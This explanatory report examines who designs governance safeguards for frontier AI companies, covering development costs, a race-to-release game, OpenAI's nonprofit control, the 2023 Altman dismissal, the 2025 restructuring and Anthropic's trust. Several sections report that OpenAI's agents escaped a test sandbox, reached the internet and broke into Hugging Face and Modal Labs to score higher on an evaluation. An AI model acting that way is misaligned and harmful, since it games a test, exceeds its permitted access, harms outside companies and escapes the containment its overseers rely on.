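# Who designs the safeguards for AI built by profit-motivated companies

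## Why private companies build the most capable AI, and why that causes concern

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train nearly all of them, and these companies have to earn a return for the investors who fund the work. They also make most of the decisions about safety, such as how long to test a model, whether to release it and when to switch it off. An institutional safeguard is a rule, body or legal duty that limits these decisions. It can be a company charter, a statute or an inspector with the power to refuse a release. Technical protections inside a model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon, are a separate matter. Researchers, officials and the companies themselves disagree about who should design institutional safeguards.

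### What it costs to build a frontier model

Companies build frontier AI mainly because few others can afford it. Training a model means running a very large number of specialised chips for months, and the bill grows every year. *The finances of AI*, a running set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. By contrast, the US government's entire 2021 budget for non-defence academic research in AI was $1.5 billion.

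The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing an AI model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 per cent of it went into the runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A newcomer therefore has to spend mostly on finding out what works. A rival that learns this from the leader can copy the result for much less, which probably shortens any lead and gives the leader a reason to hurry.

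AI companies cannot pay for the infrastructure they plan to build out of earnings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) put the largest companies' plans at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits. They depend on investors and on the big cloud companies. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and took on investors because it needed outside funding.

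AI researchers moved to industry, where the computing power was. Two decades ago about a fifth of new AI PhDs went into industry, and by 2023 around 70 per cent did, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman wrote in Just Security. That trend has since eased. Industry hired 280 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while university hires rose from 79 to 145, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Industry still took about 63 per cent of the 2024 graduates.

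Industry's dominance in producing models has not eased. Universities released most of the significant machine-learning models of 2014. In 2025 industry produced 87 of the 95 models that Stanford HAI counted as notable, or 91.6 per cent, and academia produced one. OpenAI alone produced 19. The count comes from a hand-picked database that doesn't cover every model, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that industry produces most notable models.

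### The incentive to rush

An externality is a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. OpenAI disclosed a clear example in July 2026. Its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) counted the incident among the events that turned industry opinion towards a slowdown.

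Company law does not reliably make directors weigh such costs. Directors and trustees owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for those they serve and not for themselves. In an ordinary company, directors broadly serve the shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. However, this legal form does not fix how much weight directors must give to the people affected.

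A race between two companies, with invented numbers, illustrates the concern. Each company can rush out its next model or wait until it has finished testing. The company that releases first earns 10 and the other earns 1, or each earns 5 if they tie. Each rushed release harms outsiders by 8.

| Invented example | Company A earns | Company B earns | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 5 | 5 | 0 | +10 |
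| A rushes, B waits | 10 | 1 | −8 | +3 |
| A waits, B rushes | 1 | 10 | −8 | +3 |
| Both rush | 5 | 5 | −16 | −6 |

If company B waits, company A earns 10 by rushing and 5 by waiting. If B rushes, A earns 5 by rushing and 1 by waiting. A earns more by rushing in either case, and B faces the same payoffs, so both rush. After subtracting the 8 in harm that each company causes by rushing, the total is −6, compared with +10 if both had waited. Neither company has to be greedy or careless for this to happen, as long as each leaves that harm out of its accounts.

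Axios called the real race a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best move leaves both worse off. The invented race is worse, because the companies have no reason of their own to want a pact. They earn 5 each whether both rush or both wait, and other people bear all the harm. That changes if the companies bear a little of the harm themselves. Suppose each rushed release also costs each company 1. The companies then earn 3 each if both rush and 5 each if both wait, yet rushing is still the better move for each (9 against 5 if the rival waits, 3 against 0 if it rushes). This version is a true prisoner's dilemma, and it is closer to what people inside the industry describe. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international means of slowing development, arguing that no company could realistically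 slow down alone.

The example also shows roughly how strong a safeguard has to be. In the original version, an added cost to the company of more than 5 per rushed release makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. That cost could come from a fine, a court award or lost customers.

The table simplifies a good deal. It sets the loss from delaying a model's benefits at zero. Real companies also face this choice at every release, so one might wait in the hope that the other will wait next time, provided each can see what the other is doing. Nobody knows the true size of the 8, and a company that sincerely thinks its model is safe will put it near zero, which is one reason to want someone else's estimate.

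### Why governments lag

Governments could impose the missing cost, but their rules have come later than the models, partly because legislative procedure is slow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this point in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Congress can take several years to act, and in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Europe moved earlier, but although the European Parliament passed its draft of the EU's AI Act in June 2023, the European Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. Amodei concedes that there is often a good reason for this slowness, because governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily.

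Expertise is scarcer in government too. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2023 that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing". Political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who ran an AI company at the time, quoted him with some sympathy in *The AI power paradox* (2023). In Stanford HAI's figures, under 2 per cent of new AI PhDs took government jobs in 2024. Governments can partly fix this by paying higher salaries.

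Hiring experts does not give a government the information that a company keeps to itself. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models. Officials can get those facts only if the company volunteers them or the law compels it to, and drafting a sensible law requires some knowledge of what to ask for. Chesterman connected this with the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who observed half a century ago that a technology is easy to control while its harms are still unknown but expensive to control once they are clear. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review for policymakers, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk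 falling behind accelerating capabilities* summarised it as a choice between acting slowly, which may expose citizens to harm, and acting without technical understanding, which may produce bad rules.

Countries also fear losing the AI race to each other. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that Washington and Beijing each see a rival's lead as a greater danger than the technology itself. Three years later, Axios reported that US companies and policymakers still feared China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone. A government that restrains its own companies is in the same position as the company that waits in the two-company example, and better procedures or more experts at home will not change that.

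### Who should design the safeguards

One answer is that the companies themselves should design the safeguards. Jade Leung, then a researcher in AI governance, made this case in a 2018 talk, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019). Leung argued that companies see where the technology is going before anyone else does, have the experts, and already operate across borders, where a national regulator cannot follow. Companies have selfish reasons to act responsibly too, since behaving well early can head off clumsy regulation later, and offending the public loses them customers and staff. There were also precedents, such as firms that make DNA to order, which began screening customers for malicious intent on their own initiative a couple of years before US policy adopted the practice.

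Leung claimed that companies should lead, but not that they would be enough. They cannot pass laws, and outsiders monitor compliance better. The main objection is that a company that writes its own limits is judging its own case. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, told Business Standard in August 2026 that developers are often best placed to understand how their models fail, but that there is an inherent tension when the same organisation creates a technology and certifies its safety. The DNA precedent also applies only as far as the situations match. Leung gave no sign that a firm fell behind its competitors by screening its orders, whereas in the invented example the company that waits alone drops from 5 to 1.

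The most hopeful argument for leaving safeguards to companies is that concern for their reputation might lead them to invest in safety. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that customers could make companies compete on safeguards. A hospital or bank has to defend the decisions it makes with an AI system, so it should prefer a supplier that can show who checked the system and who could have stopped it. The first company to show this would then make the first sales. They add that this happens only if buyers ask; otherwise the careful company pays for safeguards and gets nothing back.

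The evidence from Leung's talk is mixed. An audience member recalled that Google declined to sell AI to the government after its engineers protested, while Microsoft went ahead. Leung replied that some companies care a great deal about such things and others do not, and get away with it. Reputation is also less likely to prevent externalities, because buyers care most about harm to themselves. A hospital will want to know whether a model misreads scans, but has much less reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger break into a power company. In the invented race, reputation would work only if customers punished harm to third parties by more than 5 per release.

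Elected governments are the second candidate, and some of the companies endorse them. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules and safeguards (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The same month, Amodei proposed compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block dangerous models, similar to how the United States certifies aircraft. Governments have a legitimacy that companies lack, and they can legally bind companies that would otherwise rush.

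The main objection, as the previous section described, is that the rules may arrive late and that officials who depend on companies for information may write them badly. Chesterman suspected that the largest companies ask for regulation partly because they hope for friendly rules that burden their competitors. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to suit the regulated firms instead of the public. Amodei worries that governments could also abuse AI, for surveillance or for autonomous weapons that would obey an unlawful order, so the power to block a model needs narrow limits and protection against political favouritism.

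National rules also do not address the race between nations. Chesterman proposed an international agency to do so, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. In August 2026, Business Standard reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for an oversight body partly modelled on the IAEA. Chesterman acknowledged that the comparison has weak points, because nuclear energy involves specific materials that are hard to hide and states negotiated the IAEA with Hiroshima and Nagasaki fresh in memory.

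The third answer is to take the building of frontier AI out of private hands, or at least out of purely private ones. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) sets out a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies that would carry out frontier training runs itself, at a few heavily secured sites. The partners would agree on a pilot and run it, invest more if it goes well, absorb the remaining private projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would hold the partnership together. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, so a group of states that controls them can decide who is able to train a frontier model. Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one run by a technology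 giant or a single state.

In the example, the partnership merges companies A and B, so the merged company has no domestic rival to race. But the plan leaves agreement with foreign rivals until last, and the project might well speed them up in the meantime. Belfield accepts that such institutions may take years or decades to build, which is the plainest objection to relying on them now. The scheme also assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power. If someone finds a way to reach the same capabilities with far less, controlling the chips will give the partnership much less control over AI. The concern about state power is also stronger here than with a regulator, because the governments would own the most capable systems as well as supervise them. Like a company, a public project would need someone able to stop it.

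### Five questions to ask of any safeguard

A charter, a company policy, a contract with an inspector and a statute can be compared by asking who holds which power under each. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three questions for any organisation that builds or uses frontier AI: who inside it can say no and who answers for saying yes, who outside it checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens once AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. They accept an answer only if it contains a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested, or else an admission that nobody has. Three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the subject. The test is still useful, and most of it carries over into five questions suited to company safeguards.

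1. Who wrote the safeguard? The author chooses what counts as a danger and what falls outside the rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of stop powers with a list of triggers so narrow that they never apply.

2. Who can change it? A company that can rewrite its own limit is most tempted to do so when a rival pulls ahead, which is when the limit matters.

3. Who can check that the company keeps it? This covers what the checker sees, who pays the checker and who can dismiss them. The accountants Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron and signed its books. Time matters as well. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, and only an audit in July brought out what it meant, and those were insiders with full access.

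4. Who can stop the company? The right to warn or to publish is not enough here. A power that nobody has ever used or tested is, for Rosenbacke and colleagues, "a claim, not a fact". Their cautionary case is the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and held broad powers over it. The regulator used many of them but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

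5. What does a breach cost? Having to explain a decision differs from suffering a consequence for it, and a company can do the first at length without the second. In the invented race the consequence has to be worth more than 5 to the company, and the company has to expect it before the release, while it can still choose to wait.

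## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control of a business

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The founders set OpenAI up as a nonprofit in 2015 so that the people making the final decisions about powerful AI would have no duty to make money for anyone. Investors have had a share in OpenAI since 2019, on terms that became more favourable to them in 2025. An earlier attempt to shield DeepMind, an AI company in London, from commercial pressure depended on a promise from its buyer.

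### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. In an interview, *The many challenges of AI safety*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby said the sale was conditional on Google not putting the technology to military use and on an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership overseeing it. The founders may have accepted less money to get these terms. The Guardian's January 2017 article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* reports that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the highest, and that it won partly because of the promise of a neutral board.

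By then nobody outside could tell whether the board did anything. The public had learned of it from a leak, and DeepMind refused to name the members or describe their discussions. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said only that the board had met and was mostly educating its members about the issues. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defended this silence, arguing that a board for long-term questions should be done well rather than quickly. By contrast, DeepMind's second panel, for its health projects, had publicly named, unpaid members who could speak freely and planned to issue a statement every year.

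According to Mallaby, Hassabis campaigned secretly from 2016 to 2019 for Google to agree to an independent safety board. DeepMind's founders also wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control the AI they were developing. They failed, and in April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research, according to the Wall Street Journal report behind Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The founders had been able to bargain while Google was trying to buy the company. Once Google owned it, there was no way to enforce Google's promise, as far as outsiders could see.

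### The nonprofit and its capped-profit company

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December the two became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new nonprofit research lab. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their fiduciary duty to the mission. The founders planned to make their findings public and royalty-free.

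The mission helped with hiring too. OpenAI paid less than Facebook or Google and offered no stock options, yet Greg Brockman, another founder, drew up a list of leading researchers and recruited nine of them as the first employees. OpenAI spent $7 million on its first 52 employees in 2016. Donations could cover that, but not the computing power that larger models needed.

In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary with a limit on what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. If a $10 million investment earned $1.5 billion, for example, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. A cap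 of 100 times on the first $1 billion would be $100 billion.

The cap would affect investors only after an extraordinary success. Below it, they gained as much from an extra dollar of profit as ordinary shareholders would. In the hypothetical race between two companies, a cap this high would not change the choice between earning 10 and earning 5. The cap addressed a different worry, that whoever built AGI first would end up with a huge share of the world's wealth.

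In the meantime, the founders relied on the nonprofit's board to restrain the business. The board governed the subsidiary, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft got no seat on the board, and its rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which the nonprofit reserved the right to govern. OpenAI had also made an unusual promise in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first.

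Once the research moved into the subsidiary, little remained in the nonprofit. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and in 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned that tax filings are a poor guide to whether OpenAI serves its charitable mission. Still, the filings suggest that the nonprofit had become mainly a board of directors overseeing a large company.

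### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members (the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. The only reason they gave in their statement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did, and Brockman resigned the same day.

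Investors and executives pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. The talks failed on Sunday night, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as the second interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by the economist Larry Summers and a new chair, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce.

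The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new directors, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, though his conduct had not required dismissal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Altman then rejoined the board.

The dismissal failed because OpenAI's value lay in people who could resign and in computers that belonged to Microsoft. Employees had a lot of money at stake, since a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion and would have let them sell their shares. Many were also loyal to Altman, and the directors had told them almost nothing that might change their minds. Neither investors nor Microsoft had a vote, but OpenAI would need investors' money again and relied on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's models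 and was ready to hire anyone who left, so employees could carry out their threat to resign without losing much.

The directors could have refused to give way. Toner reportedly told executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duties, but destroying the company would not have stopped the work, because most of the same people would have continued it at Microsoft with no nonprofit overseeing them.

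Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the board had been prepared to give such reasons on the first day, some of the staff might have sided with it. Even so, dismissing the chief executive is a clumsy way to control a company. It doesn't settle whether a particular model is safe to release, and it forces every employee to take a side.

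### The restructuring of October 2025

In May 2024, the new board set up a Safety and Security Committee of directors, with 90 days to produce recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of its four leaders. Fortune (2024) noted that he had dismantled OpenAI's existing safety team only weeks earlier, and that Jan Leike, one of the senior people who left, had been especially critical of the company. In August, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, had joined the board and the committee. Altman was still a committee member then, but he left it in September, when Kolter became chair. The board also gave the committee authority over safety and security practices, in a document that OpenAI has not made public.

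The Conversation reported that the money investors put into OpenAI in late 2024, $6.6 billion, would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company, in which investors could own shares with no cap on their profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed such a change. A public benefit corporation would run the entire business, and the nonprofit would concentrate on charity in fields such as health care, education and science.

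The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to object because both supervise charities in their states, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that operates in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024, retained independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with Rob Bonta of California. In May 2025, after pressure from both, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control.

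Jennings and Bonta let the revised plan go ahead on 28 October 2025, in return for 20 commitments. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes "extensive negotiations" over a year and a half. The terms, which no legislature wrote or approved, were a bargain between a company that wanted permission and two attorneys general who could take it to court.

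The table follows a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a campaign that had opposed the original plan.

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appointment of directors; approval of safety decisions |
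| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the powers above |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a right to more shares |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion and gave up its claim to profits above the caps. An investor whose $10 million grows to $1.5 billion now keeps all of it, while the Foundation profits from its 26 per cent stake however successful the company is. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely enormous profits are and on the exact levels of the old caps, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

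The Foundation will also get additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That would take the company's valuation from about $500 billion at the time to roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain objected that this gives the Foundation, which is supposed to say when to wait, a reason to favour speed.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets. However, Not For Private Gain found in the corporate filings that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve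 months, but they could still remove a few directors who seemed too devoted to the mission.

The most unusual term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance such interests. If directors in the invented race followed this rule, they would ignore the 10 and the 5 and consider only the harm of 8 to outsiders.

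There are two ways to avoid this rule without openly breaking it. The company could classify a decision as commercial, since OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Or directors could argue in good faith that a quick release serves humanity, because the mission includes spreading AI's benefits as well as avoiding its dangers. Not For Private Gain faulted the duty for not explicitly covering other areas where money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

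The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend the board's meetings and receives the same information as the directors. A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand further precautions and can halt even a release that meets the company's own risk thresholds. This power is much better suited to a dispute about a model than the power the board used in 2023, when it dismissed a popular chief executive. A delay of a few weeks gives employees little reason to resign.

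California's attorney general gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of the company's mission or a weakening of the special shares. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a transaction at the Foundation's expense, and can also meet senior company staff every quarter and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

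The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. It gives the attorney general notice of these changes but no express veto. An attorney general who objected would probably have to sue. Not For Private Gain argued that the officials could in principle act against the Foundation's directors if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. To do that, they would need to know how the committee reached its decision.

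### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, had already sued in 2024 to enforce its original purpose. He claimed that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of profit. By then Musk ran a rival AI company, so winning would also have helped him commercially.

Musk lost in May 2026 because he had brought his claims too late. The time limit for such claims generally starts when the claimant knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong, and OpenAI had created its for-profit arm five years before the lawsuit. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. It stands while Musk appeals.

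The law usually relies on attorneys general to enforce a charity's purpose. A private person must show a right to sue and must sue in time. The case leaves Bonta and Jennings as the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI to its mission, so outside enforcement depends heavily on two offices with many other duties. OpenAI's directors also testified under oath in the case, and most of what the public knows about the safety committee's work comes from that testimony.

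### A year under the agreements

Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release. In many other cases it had asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter recalled no pushback from the company. The committee has therefore used its power to delay a release, which was the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed, and the company complied.

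The testimony left out which models the committee had delayed, how long the delays lasted and what dangers prompted them. A company loses little by accepting a short delay it half expected. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if the committee held back a flagship model for months while a rival released its own.

The most serious failure of the year, the break-in at Hugging Face, happened during internal testing of models that the public could not yet use. The committee has the final say on releases, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, a Spanish-language version of a story by the technology outlet TechCrunch. The harm occurred before the models reached that stage. The agreements also let the committee oversee how the company develops models, but it can only do this well if somebody tells it what is going on.

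Not For Private Gain (2026) pressed this point in a September assessment. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote it with Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of the advocacy group Encode AI. They could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures, some of which OpenAI's staff had noticed weeks before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

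They also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a grant-making organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than the critics think. Still, it is consistent with the Foundation's focus on grants. The Foundation has hired people to run them and pledged in March 2026 to give away $1 billion over the following year, as WTOP News reported. A small part of that would pay for a capable staff of investigators.

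Critics' other main complaint is that the two boards overlap. The Foundation's directors could dismiss the company's directors, but for most of the year all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. The agreements required the Foundation to have a second director who served only on its own board by late October, and it appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September.

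Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. He also remains a senior adviser at the US government centre that evaluates frontier models, and has promised to stay out of its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. This protects the government's judgement of OpenAI from a conflict of interest, but also removes a leading expert from the evaluations.

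In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

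OpenAI probably would not have chosen him if it had wanted a quiet board. However, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, and every committee member other than Kolter and Christiano must be one of those nine.

The overlap matters less for decisions on safety and security, where the company's directors may consider only the mission, so a person on both boards has the same duty on each. On other decisions the duties differ, and the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors is a weak check if they would have to replace themselves. Directors who spend most of a meeting on revenue and investors also seem unlikely to put both out of mind when the next item is a safety decision. The agreements provide for annual training on the directors' duties, which the company's compliance officer helps to deliver.

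Some directors have financial interests of their own. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by campaigners who had complained to Bonta in May about the board overlap, drew on documents from the Musk trial. It lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in the company. It puts Altman's holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner.

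The campaigners call this a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings weaken the requirement for a majority of independent directors, because the company's board decides which of its members count as independent. The holdings alone do not prove that OpenAI paid too much or that anyone broke a rule, and OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

Not For Private Gain reviewed all 20 commitments. It marked five as kept and presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It judged three potentially broken: the mission-only duty, the supply of staff and resources to the Foundation, and the independent majority. The other four were partly kept, uncertain or not yet due. Lawyers who had followed the agreements closely for a year could thus confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. The attorneys general can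 find out more in their regular meetings, but nothing about those meetings is public.

Their case on the mission-only duty is weaker than the rest because they infer from the Hugging Face incident and other failures that the company may not have put safety first. A company can also have a serious accident through carelessness or ignorance, without any director having weighed profit against safety. Determining which happened would require records of who knew what and what they decided.

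*OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, granting that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. OpenAI's mission statement in a 2023 tax filing referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the next year's filing left out "safely", as The Conversation reported. This change is probably less important than it sounds. The agreements tie the company to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no change to that mission since the restructuring. The company must also follow the 2018 charter, which includes long-term safety among its principles. The campaigners' other complaint, that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, is harder to dismiss because it concerns what the company does.

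OpenAI does not appear to have answered either assessment point by point. The OpenAI Foundation came closest to replying when it announced Christiano's appointment, crediting the two attorneys general with strengthening its governance and welcoming directors who are ready to challenge prevailing assumptions. According to Cadena 3, OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the incidents. The company has asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits.

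OpenAI has faced few consequences for breaches so far. Bonta's office has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Neither inquiry has yet led to a penalty. OpenAI must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published the first report by September 2026 and does not seem to have done so since, although the restructuring is now more than a year old.

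OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's special shares and the committee's contract will survive the sale. The memorandum protects the special shares fairly well, since the company cannot weaken them without the Foundation's written consent and the attorney general must get 21 days' notice of any such plan. It is harder to judge how well the contract is protected. Bonta's office is entitled to a copy and to any material amendments, but investors who buy the public shares may never see it.

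## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a public benefit corporation. A small group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees own no stake in the company, so they gain nothing when it makes money.

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, where its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written most of the charter. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Israel said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board, and its stockholders had a way to override them.

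### The trustees

The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that Anthropic picked the first five trustees itself in 2023. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and three people who ran charitable organisations: Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson. Trustees serve one-year terms. Those in office choose the next ones after consulting Anthropic, which gives the company some influence over the choice, but it has not disclosed any power to veto their choices.

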